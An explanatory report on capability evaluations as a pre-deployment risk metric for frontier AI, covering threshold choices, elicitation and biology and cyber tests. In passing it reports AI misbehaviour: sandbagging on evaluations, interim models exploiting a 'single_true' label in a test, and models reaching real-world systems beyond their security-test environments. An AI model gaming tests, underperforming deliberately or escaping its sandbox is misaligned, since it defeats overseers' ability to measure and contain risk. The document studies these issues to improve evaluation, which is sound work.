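# Model capability evaluations as a measure of risk before deployment: strengths, costs and need for updating

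## What a risk metric is, and how capability evaluations were rated

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do when testers get the best performance they can from it. They might ask the model to plan a laboratory procedure or break into a practice computer network. AI developers and government institutes run such tests on general-purpose models because useful abilities can also be dangerous. For example, a model that helps chemists find new medicines may also help someone find a new toxin.

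Nobody can observe in advance how much harm releasing a model could do. Developers and regulators therefore need a risk metric, a quantity they can measure now that gives some indication of harm that might come later. Capability evaluations are one candidate. Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) rates eleven candidates on seven criteria. Both researchers worked on AI regulation at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford. Their comparison is a convenient starting point, though parts of it are dated.

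### Risk, proxy, capability and propensity

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. It gives the hypothetical example of a company whose release adds 0.01% to the risk that a malicious actor will succeed in acquiring a biological weapon. Older industries have real figures. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

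A proxy is something measurable that stands in for something hard to measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites an example from banking as a model for AI rules. US law treats a bank with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important and subjects it to closer supervision. Assets serve as a proxy for the damage the bank's collapse would do to everyone else, because anyone can read them off a balance sheet, while the damage is much harder to work out.

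A capability is something a model can do, such as finding an unknown flaw in software, whereas a propensity is something it tends to do in ordinary use. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) as an example of a propensity in its account of the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. The code asks developers to examine both capabilities and propensities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also lists both as things to assess, and describes the science of evaluating either as not fully mature.

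The distinction limits what evaluators can learn from a capability evaluation. Ability matters most for deliberate misuse, because the user supplies the bad intention. If the concern is that a model might mislead its own operators, evaluators also need to know whether it is inclined to do so.

### From training compute to risk

Most of the argument over metrics is about how directly each one measures harm. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

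Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A single Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A training run of 10^26 operations, a figure that recurs in regulation, would need about 530,000 A100s running at full speed for a week.

Loss is a model's prediction error. In pretraining, the long first stage of training, the model reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of one quarter every time would have a loss of log 4, or about 1.39 with natural logarithms. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so this model's perplexity would be 4, as if it were guessing among four equally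 likely tokens. Lower loss and perplexity mean better predictions.

Researchers have found that loss falls in a regular way as training compute rises, a pattern known as a scaling law. The pattern holds for a given model design and training method, but both improve over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists better data, optimisation techniques and new architectures, among other things, as ways to raise capability without more compute. The same amount of compute therefore produces a stronger model each year. Scaling laws also only summarise past training runs, and Heim and Koessler concede that the laws may not hold for ever.

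Capability changes less smoothly than loss as models get larger. On some tasks, larger models did worse before they did better. On others, an ability seems to appear suddenly even though loss falls smoothly. Part of this suddenness comes from how tests are scored. A mathematics test that gives credit only for fully correct answers will show sudden improvement where a test with partial credit would show gradual improvement.

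Measures of pretraining missed more of the gains in capability after 2024. Once pretraining is over, developers improve a model mainly through reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and the training process rewards success. Heim and Koessler knew that such post-training work could be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, but they expected that it would not let a model overtake whole generations of larger ones. In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models back to GPT-3.5, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out that GPT-4's loss differs little from that of GPT-5.2, a model almost three years younger. On that reading, nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

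Developers can also use computing power after training, when the model is answering. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord warned that enough of it could make a model with modest training compute as powerful as models with far more. He also noted that many techniques of that time hit a plateau beyond which extra computing did nothing. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who count using more computing power at the answering stage among four ways to reach frontier ability with little training compute. The others are fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model.

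Better testing cannot solve the remaining problem of inferring risk from capability, because much of what determines risk lies outside the model. Heim and Koessler name the number, skill and willingness of malicious actors, society's ability to cope with attacks and accidents, and whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. For example, an ability to find software flaws raises the risk if criminals use it first and may lower it if the software's maintainers do. Greater accuracy can also have opposing effects, because a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes but people rely on it more, so each mistake does more harm. Heim and Koessler found no data to show which effect is larger.

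Errors accumulate along a chain like this. Nobody has put reliable numbers on the links, but suppose each had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors. Training compute, three links away from risk, would then correlate with it at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5, while a perfect measurement of capability, one link away, would correlate at 0.8. This is the basic case for testing what a model can do instead of measuring what went into it. Real tests measure capability imperfectly, which reduces this advantage.

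### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

To use a metric for decisions, someone must set a threshold, the value at which action is required. Koessler and colleagues distinguish three such thresholds and assign each a different role.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model receives extra scrutiny. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 operations and requires developers of models above it to notify the European Commission and evaluate the models, among other duties. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, no longer in force, set a reporting threshold at 10^26. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as an "initial filter", an easy way to pick out the models that deserve a closer look.

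A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give working instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, at which a developer or regulator requires extra safeguards. When a model reaches the threshold, the developer must add those safeguards before going ahead, or pause. By 2024, several leading developers had written such thresholds into their safety policies.

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone judges acceptable. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues call risk thresholds the ideal way to determine when more safety measures are necessary, "though immature", because a threshold is only as good as the risk estimate compared with it. AI has few past incidents, so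 the estimates rely on risk models and expert opinion. A company that wants to release its product also has a strong incentive to estimate low.

Koessler and colleagues propose using the two better measures, risk estimates and capability evaluations, in sequence. A company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then maps the ways a model's abilities could lead to harm, estimates the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit, and sets the capability threshold there. After that, its decisions rest mainly on capability evaluations, and the risk estimate explains the choice of threshold. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly skipped the risk estimate. The companies asked whether an ability could possibly cause large-scale harm, but seldom how likely that was.

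The vocabulary is not settled, so a threshold's name in a company document is not a reliable guide to what it measures. In its 2023 policy, for instance, OpenAI called levels of capability "risk thresholds".

### The 2024 ratings

The table gives Heim and Koessler's ratings for five of their eleven metrics. One of these, effective compute, is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms. It measures how much more compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance without those improvements.

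| Criterion | Training compute | Loss | Capability evaluations | Effective compute | Risk estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with risk | Medium | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | High |
| Ease of measurement | High | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Difficulty of circumvention | High | High | Low to medium | Medium | Medium |
| Measurable before development | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
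| Measurable before deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Externally verifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Correlation with cost | High | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Frequency of updates required | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low to medium | Low |

(Heim and Koessler treat the two "measurable" rows as one criterion. A high rating is good news everywhere except in the last row, where it means more work.)

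Correlation with risk is the most important criterion, and metrics closer to harm in the chain mostly rate higher on it. Risk estimates, which are direct estimates of harm, rate high. Training compute, which is furthest from harm, rates medium. Capability evaluations fall between the two.

The order nearly reverses for ease of measurement. Anyone with a model's specifications or hardware records can calculate its training compute. Measuring capability takes far more effort, and researchers disagree about what an adequate test looks like. Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change the answer. The worst problem for safety is that it is very hard to prove a model lacks an ability, so evaluations can produce many false negatives, in which they miss an ability the model has.

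Difficulty of circumvention is how hard it is for a developer to lower a metric's reading without lowering the danger. Capability evaluations get their lowest rating on this criterion, low to medium. A company could choose convenient tests, or build a model that does badly on the test and well at the real task. The model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. By contrast, a developer who games the training compute metric by cutting compute generally ends up with a weaker model.

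The metrics in the table differ most in when they are available. A developer plans its training compute before training starts, but it can test capabilities only once a model exists, which is still in time for the decision to release. Heim and Koessler thought forecasts of a model's capabilities highly unreliable because forecasters disagreed so much. The table's "yes" for risk estimates before development is somewhat doubtful for the same reason. Experts can estimate risk that early, but Heim and Koessler would use their estimates only as one input to a decision.

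External verifiability means that an outsider can confirm a measurement, ideally without seeing trade secrets. Companies that rent out computing power can check how much a developer used without learning about the model's design. To check a capability result, an outsider needs much more information and may have to rerun the tests. In 2024, regulators often lacked the expertise to do this.

The next criterion, "correlation with cost", refers to the cost of building the model. The expense of testing it belongs under ease of measurement. Heim and Koessler count a strong correlation as an advantage because a rule based on such a metric will apply to rich developers and not to start-ups and universities. They estimate that the compute for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million in 2024, and for 10^26 operations about $70 million. Capability evaluations rate medium to high on this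 criterion because capable models were mostly expensive to build.

The rating for frequency of updates is also easy to misread. The table rates capability evaluations medium, the same as training compute. Yet elsewhere Heim and Koessler call training compute durable and warn that capability benchmarks, standard sets of test questions, "may quickly become outdated". They do not explain the difference, but the two passages most likely concern different things. Their discussion of updating is about where a regulator should set a threshold, and a capability threshold can stay the same for a long time, since help with a biological weapon will be as unwelcome in five years as it is now. However, models may soon answer every question on a test for that ability correctly, which would make the test outdated. The "medium" rating is therefore probably not a forecast of how long a test will last.

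They call the table a "first-pass ranking". The ratings are judgements supported by argument and citations, and the difference between "medium" and "medium to high" is not calculated. In places their prose is harsher than the table. They describe capability evaluations as difficult to measure, easy to circumvent and difficult to verify externally, but the corresponding ratings are medium, low to medium, and medium.

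The loss column shows how misleading the judgements can be. Taken literally, it makes loss at least as good as capability evaluations on every criterion and better on two. That is hard to reconcile with Heim and Koessler's own chain, in which loss is a step further from risk. They also remark that effective compute calculated from loss tracks risk only as well as training compute does, which would make the right rating "medium".

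The question became practical in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use loss to compare their models and to inform common safety standards. Loss would give regulators some useful information. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), writing for the evaluation organisation METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss of OpenAI's models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But models' capabilities also improved rapidly during the long period before 2026 when loss was fairly flat, and a limit on loss would not have detected that progress.

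Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, made the corresponding objection in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. He values loss as a research tool, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. The table's "high" rating for difficulty of circumvention also looks doubtful, since a developer could stay within a limit on loss and still make its models more capable through reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz, who favours publishing the figures, adds that companies split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. After two years of evidence, capability evaluations compare better with loss than the ratings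 suggest, mainly because loss looks like a weaker metric than its ratings implied.

### The options in the California report

Bommasani and colleagues approached the choice from the legislator's side. Governor Gavin Newsom asked for their report in September 2024, the month he vetoed a state bill, SB 1047, that would have singled out models costing more than $100 million to train. They sort possible thresholds by what a law would look at:

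- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of the model, in money or training compute;
- the model itself, for example its score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities;
- its impact, for example its number of commercial users.

Capability evaluations belong to the third group. The report's comparison from outside AI is the US limit on lead in children's products, which is based on laboratory tests of the product, regardless of the factory's size.

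They advise starting from the purpose of the law. A legislature that wants to protect small firms can count employees, and one that wants to prevent misuse of dangerous abilities should look at evaluation results. They add that it also matters in practice when the quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can check it. All three considerations have counterparts in Heim and Koessler's table.

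The two papers differ somewhat on the last of these, ease of verification. Heim and Koessler rate training compute as easier to verify. Bommasani and colleagues accept that the operators of computing facilities may be able to verify it, but note that other outsiders may be unable to see a developer's computers, whereas they could reproduce an evaluation result themselves. Both points are sound, because which metric is easier to check depends on whether the checker has access to the data centre or to the model.

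Bommasani and colleagues advise against thresholds based on characteristics of the developer, because companies with few employees, such as DeepSeek, have built some of the most influential models. They also advise against using training compute alone. They call thresholds based on evaluation results promising, but say nobody has yet settled which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use in law. They want any law to let regulators change the metric as well as the threshold's value.

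## How a capability evaluation produces a result

Evaluators make many of their most important choices before they run the model. They describe a way harm could happen, find the step where a model would help most, and build a task that represents that step. Then they elicit the model's best performance, score it, and compare the score with a threshold they set in advance. Bommasani and colleagues left open which evaluations are trustworthy enough to use in law, and the answer depends on how well evaluators carry out these steps.

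### From a feared harm to a task

A threat model describes how harm could happen. It specifies who would do the harm, what they would need, and what stands in their way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, the safety report that the company published with its flagship model in September 2026, includes three threat models for cyberattacks. One describes a major intrusion into the international financial system. For biology, OpenAI separates a novice who wants to produce a known threat from an expert who wants to create a new one, because they lack different things.

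Evaluators next look for the bottleneck, the part of the route where most attempts would fail. OpenAI hypothesizes that novices mainly lack laboratory skill, especially troubleshooting and tacit knowledge, which people pick up by doing the work and seldom write down. A model that recites a published procedure would not help a novice much, but one that can work out why the procedure failed might. For experts, OpenAI thinks the bottlenecks include creative ideas and designing new pathogens. These are informed guesses, and if the real obstacle is something else, such as getting hold of materials, even an excellent test of troubleshooting will be a poor measure of risk.

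Evaluators build substitute tasks because nobody can responsibly test the harmful act itself. In biology, the substitute can be very different from the act. In one of OpenAI's tests, a model has to predict how viruses that infect bacteria will evolve. OpenAI accepts that this ability is not directly relevant to a threat, but argues that a more advanced form of it could be. In cybersecurity, the substitute can be much closer, because an attack on a private copy of a web browser uses the same steps as an attack on somebody else's.

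Finally, evaluators decide in advance what score on each test would be worrying. OpenAI calls this an indicative threshold. Its capability thresholds are instead written descriptions of abilities, set out in its Preparedness Framework, the policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and how it responds. The "High" threshold in biology, for example, is the ability to give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. No test score is equivalent to that description, so people have to judge whether the scores together show that a model has reached the threshold.

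Indicative thresholds often come from the scores of human experts. OpenAI had no such scores for its newest biology tests, so it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and it admits that setting the thresholds was difficult. Some tests have no indicative threshold. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying this about a simulated laboratory project that it gave to GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model. Such a test can inform a discussion, but a model cannot pass or fail it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) therefore has separate headings for the tests used to assess a capability threshold and for "additional informational assessments".

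### Four kinds of test

The simplest kind of test is a set of questions. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. It has 322 questions written by PhD-level virologists. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements about it. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Guessing hardly helps, because four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024. SecureBio leaves out overtly hazardous material and asks about practical methods that have both peaceful and harmful uses.

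The result is a percentage that evaluators can compare with people's scores. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on this test, and GPT-6 Astra scored 55.78%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that its successor scored about 61%, both on the original test and on a revised version that is harder to pass by shortcuts. The matching scores are some evidence that the model was not relying on shortcuts.

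A question set does not test most of the work that surrounds a question in practice. Whoever wrote a question has already picked out the relevant facts and described them clearly, which a confused beginner in a laboratory may be unable to do. Separate answers also cannot show whether a model can keep a long project on course.

Agent tasks test that second ability. An AI agent is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps. Evaluators give it a goal and a simulated environment, such as a computer running a flawed program, and check whether it reached the goal. They also get a record of everything it did. In OpenAI's Sandbox Bench, 22 pieces of software each protect a hidden string of text, called a flag, which the agent must retrieve. GPT-6 Astra retrieved 10 of the 22 flags, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, retrieved one. In biology, SecureBio asks agents to rebuild published AI tools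 from the scientific papers that describe them.

Simulations leave things out, such as security staff who notice an intruder or laboratory equipment that breaks. They can also contain clues that the real world would not. In one OpenAI test, the model had to find the one protein in each group of five that binds to a target, without being told that there was only one. Some interim versions of Astra inferred this from a label in the test's software that contained "single_true". OpenAI has now retired the test, partly for this reason.

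A controlled trial measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with the model or without it, for instance with only internet access. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, and the difference between their success rates is the uplift. OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o, an older model, improved experts' and novices' answers to questions relevant to biological threats. Laboratory trials resemble the harmful activity more closely, because participants have to act on the advice they get.

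These trials seldom have enough participants to measure uplift precisely. Suppose 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 8 of 40 succeed with it. The measured uplift is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −5 to +25. The model could be no help at all, or it could more than triple a beginner's chances of success. Volunteers may also give up sooner than a determined attacker would, or have less time to learn to use the model well.

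The fourth kind is open-ended probing, in which experts use the model as they see fit and record their conclusions. Turner reports that OpenAI invited two specialists in pandemic science to see whether GPT-6.2 Astra would come up with ideas for new biological threats. They kept their prompts short and open to imitate an adversary without specialist knowledge who is looking for ideas. They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

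Experts can follow up a surprising answer, which is not possible with a fixed test, and can recognise when a polished answer would not work. When Astra produced the first response to earn full marks on one of SecureBio's agent tasks, SecureBio's reviewers doubted that the response would be efficient or reliable in practice. But expert probing is hard to repeat, because other specialists might ask different questions and reach a different verdict. Outsiders also cannot easily check the verdict, because publishing the details could be dangerous.

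### Eliciting the model's best performance

Elicitation means bringing out a model's full ability in a test, and the first step is dealing with refusals. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add separate filters to block whatever gets through. Both safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. An attacker would also try hardest to defeat these safeguards, by finding a prompt that gets around them or by stealing the model and retraining it.

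Evaluators therefore ask for versions without these protections. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers tests with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, some of them on a "railfree" variant that also lacks the trained refusals. OpenAI calls its own versions of this kind "helpful-only". The scores describe the underlying model and don't show what a member of the public could get from the product, so evaluators have to test the product's protections separately.

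Removing refusals does not always raise the score. On a test of predicting how mutations change a protein, the ordinary GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35. On a test of predicting which animals' cells certain coronaviruses can enter, the helpful-only version scored higher, 0.45 to 0.42. OpenAI used the higher score in both cases, which is sensible when the aim is to find the limit of what a model can do.

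Evaluators next give the model tools. A model will do worse at statistics if it cannot run a program, so OpenAI's biology tests may include a programming environment, web search or specialised biological models. Evaluators also write scaffolding, which is software that lets a model plan, use tools and divide up a long job. In one cybersecurity test, Astra could direct up to 64 subagents, copies that each work on part of the problem.

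A model's score also depends on how much reasoning it does. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI began to report results as a curve across levels of reasoning effort instead of as a single score. A comparison on ExploitGym, a set of 869 hacking challenges, shows why. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, solved more challenges than GPT-5.6 Sol when both wrote about the same amount. But GPT-5.6 Sol reached a higher maximum, 30.3% against 22.1%, by writing much more, so which model looks more dangerous depends on how much computing the evaluator allows.

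Fine-tuning changes the model itself through a short round of extra training on examples of the task. It matters most if attackers might get their own copy of the model, since they could fine-tune it too. For Astra, OpenAI tried various kinds of prompting and scaffolding. It calls its results a "lower bound" because more fine-tuning, longer runs or better scaffolding might reveal more capability.

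### How many tries to allow

Giving the model several tries is another form of elicitation, and the effect is easy to underestimate. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time. It fails a single try with probability 0.95, and fails 20 independent tries in a row with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The chance that it succeeds at least once is therefore about 64%. In general, if p is the chance of success on one try and k is the number of tries:

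P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The formula holds for one task with a fixed p, but it can mislead if p is an average over many tasks. SRE-Bench asks models to work out how programs function without seeing their source code. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the release, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of its tasks on the first try and 68.7% within four. With p set to 55.9%, the formula would predict 96% within four, which is too high because the tasks differ in difficulty. For example, a model that always solves half the tasks and never solves the other half will still be at 50% after a thousand tries. Evaluators therefore need to measure success over repeated attempts on each task rather than extrapolate from the average.

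An evaluation should allow as many tries as a real attacker could afford. If each try costs $50 in computing and has a 5% chance of success, an attacker with $1,000 gets 20 tries and a 64% chance of at least one success. With $10,000, the attacker gets 200 tries and is almost certain to succeed. An evaluator who stopped after one try would probably record a failure and greatly understate the danger from either attacker.

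Allowing a model too many attempts at a task can overstate the danger, because extra attempts help only a user who can recognise a success and keep going after failures. A hacker working on a private copy of a program can tell at once whether an attack has worked, and loses nothing if it has not. A novice with 20 different answers to a laboratory problem has to test them to find the right one, and each test may take weeks and use up scarce materials.

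Failed attempts can also expose an attacker. If each attempt against a live network has a 5% chance of success and a 10% chance of getting the attacker caught before succeeding, the overall chance of success is at most 5/(5 + 10), or one in three, however many attempts the attacker makes.

Developers have allowed models different numbers of attempts at each task. OpenAI gave GPT-4o 10 attempts at each hacking challenge, and it completed 19% of those at high-school level and 1% of those at professional level. In later reports, OpenAI allowed five attempts on one test and four on another. It helps when evaluators publish both the average success rate and the share of tasks solved at least once, because the share matters more for an attacker who can keep trying and the average matters more for one who has a single chance. The security company Irregular published both for Astra, which solved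 nine of ten long hacking scenarios at least once, with an average success rate of 59%.

### A biology test from task to conclusion

OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench shows how the steps fit together. Its threat model is a novice who wants to produce a known biological threat and is supposedly held back by a lack of hands-on skill. OpenAI asked scientists with PhDs to write down laboratory procedures that they had personally used. If a procedure came from a publication, they had to change at least several steps so that a model could not answer from memory. They wrote three questions about each procedure. Every question introduces a realistic mistake, such as preparing a sample in the wrong way, and describes the failed result. The model has to identify and correct the mistake in its own words. After independent experts reviewed the material, there were 52 procedures and 156 questions.

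For comparison, 12 other PhD-level experts took the test. OpenAI set the indicative threshold at the 80th percentile of their scores, which was 36.4%. With so few people, that figure depends on the scores of two or three of them.

GPT-6 Astra scored 48.44%. This understates its ability, because the model had its normal safety training and refused some of the questions. OpenAI therefore also counts every refusal as a correct answer, which gives 63.46%, a deliberately high estimate. In its own tests, SecureBio leaves refused questions out of the calculation. OpenAI's two figures differ by about 15 percentage points, so Astra refused about 15% of the questions and answered about 85%. SecureBio's method would give 48.44/85, or roughly 57%. All three figures are above the threshold, so the choice of method does not affect the result here.

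On another test, it does. OpenAI uses four tests for the High threshold in biology, and Astra's results were:

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published procedures) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

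The tacit knowledge test has only 60 questions. Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16, so its score is well below the threshold if refusals count as wrong answers and well above it if they don't.

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds when refusals counted as correct. OpenAI decided to treat the model as High in biology as a precaution and to apply the safeguards for that level. It added that further trials in real laboratories may change this decision. The caution is reasonable, since Astra's scores show that it can answer written questions about failed experiments better than most experts can, but not that a beginner could carry out the work with Astra's help.

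OpenAI also thinks TroubleshootingBench may be close to saturation, the point at which models score too high for a test to separate them, and is considering retiring it. GPT-6 Luna, the fastest and cheapest model in Astra's family, also scored above the threshold, at 38.6%, which supports this view. OpenAI still uses the test for now, and lists it in the contents of its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), published at the end of October. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that scores on the High-level biology tests fell slightly with GPT-6.2, which OpenAI still kept at High.

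### Ruling an ability out and showing that it is present

Few tests can both detect a dangerous ability and rule one out. A convincing demonstration is enough to show that a model has the ability, but to rule it out, evaluators need a good reason to think that a model with the ability would have done better on the test.

For a demonstration in GPT-6 Astra's cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's experts told the model to break into a widely used web browser and gave it no ideas or technical guidance. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. The experts then asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. The model also found a way to take over a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account, in under 12 hours. These attacks are enough to show, without a statistical argument,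 that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws.

Irregular's tests of the same model show that a failed attack can be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning software with all its defences in place. The two teams may have defined "hardened" slightly differently, and OpenAI's agents had internet access while Irregular's did not. Still, someone who had seen only Irregular's result could easily have concluded that Astra lacked an ability it turned out to have.

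Even a demonstration may not meet the exact wording of a capability threshold. OpenAI explained before the launch that a model reaches "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can attack "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The demonstration covered only two systems, a browser and an operating system, so OpenAI's conclusion that Astra had reached Critical also rested on judgement and other test results.

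High scores can also come from memory. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 known flaws in one piece of browser software. In one case it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one recalled from its training. OpenAI had suspected such a problem and built a new version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra's success rate on that version was at most 31.5%. The lower figure is better evidence of ability, particularly as the model also discovered two unknown flaws during the test.

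A test meant to rule an ability out should be easier than the harmful task, so that a dangerous model would almost certainly pass it. OpenAI makes this argument for its test on protein mutations. The model is given laboratory measurements for about half of the mutations and predicts the rest. This is a more limited problem than designing something new, so a model that does badly at it probably could not do the harder task. Astra scored 0.40 against an indicative threshold of 0.60, and also fell short on the other three tests for the Critical level in biology. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat the model as Critical. That inference depends on whether the harder task requires the skill tested, and whether OpenAI got the model's best performance.

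Chance also limits what a small number of attempts can show. If a model fails a task 20 times out of 20, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time. At a 14% success rate, an attacker who tried 20 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the upper limit to 1% with the same 95% confidence, evaluators would need about 300 attempts without a success.

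A test often cannot show whether a model has an ability, so the developer has to decide what to assume. OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, as High in biology even though it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Before Astra's release, OpenAI likewise announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities. By the release, it had concluded from the demonstrations and its other tests together that Astra did reach that level.

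## How closely evaluation results track risk

Even a perfectly accurate evaluation of what a model can do would not show how much harm its release will cause. In 2024, Heim and Koessler judged the correlation between capability and harm to be medium to high, though they had little direct evidence. Researchers have since run trials of how much AI helps people with dangerous work, and governments have begun to report on real attacks.

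### Why ability and risk go together

The basic argument is that a model can't contribute to harm in ways that require abilities it lacks. If a model can't find flaws in software, a criminal can't use it to find them. Knowing a model's full ability, including what an attacker could add with tools or fine-tuning, therefore shows the most that misuse of the model could add to the risk.

Risk also tends to rise with ability because useful abilities are often dangerous. When a developer makes its model better at finding security flaws, the model becomes more useful both to the people who fix those flaws and to criminals.

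Capability doesn't always set a ceiling on risk, because a model can also do harm when it lacks an ability, for instance by giving wrong medical advice to someone who trusts it. This matters little for tests of hacking or weapons knowledge, but it means low scores on those tests don't show that a model is safe in general. Heim and Koessler warn of a "false sense of exhaustiveness", in which a developer tests a list of abilities and concludes that it has covered the risks.

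Capability evaluations are most informative about risk when they put a low limit on the harm a model could do. Once a model can help with something serious, the harm could still be anything from zero to very large.

### The same ability in different circumstances

A simple risk model shows how much the circumstances matter:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success

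Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at some kind of cyberattack, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year. A new model raises the success rate to 3% and the expected harm to $30 million, an increase of $20 million. With 20 attempts a year instead of 100, the same model would add only $4 million, but its evaluation score would be the same.

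The table varies the other factors. All the figures are invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Damage per success | Harm added a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many attackers | 100 | 1% → 3% | $10 million | $20 million |
| Few attackers | 20 | 1% → 3% | $10 million | $4 million |
| Safeguards keep the model out of 75 of the 100 attempts | 100 | 1% → 3% for the other 25 | $10 million | $5 million |
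| Victims keep good backups | 100 | 1% → 3% | $2 million | $4 million |
| The model only makes attempts cheaper | 100 → 300 | 1% | $10 million | $20 million |

In the last row, the model does not improve anyone's chance of success, but it does as much damage as in the first row because attackers can afford to try three times as often. Most capability evaluations test whether a model can do something and would miss this effect unless the evaluators also recorded what each attempt cost.

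An attack's chance of success also depends on the attacker's skill. An expert who already succeeds most of the time has little to gain from a model, and a complete beginner may be unable to use its help. People with intermediate skill could gain the most, but testing the model alone can't show which skill level benefits most.

When no malicious user is involved, the number of harmful attempts depends on the model's propensities. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. Much weaker models could have done the same, so testing for the hardest attack these models can manage would have poorly predicted whether they would go outside the test environment.

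### Trials in biology

A controlled trial comes closer than a question set to measuring the chance of success in the formula. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) observe that such trials increasingly inform deployment decisions. Biology is an obvious subject for them. Governments can restrict nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, but *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) points out that biological threats start from naturally abundant materials and need only common equipment. Skill is therefore one of the main barriers, and AI might lower it.

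Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet only. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The organisers told them each task's goal but not how to reach it, and the judges did not know which group had produced the samples.

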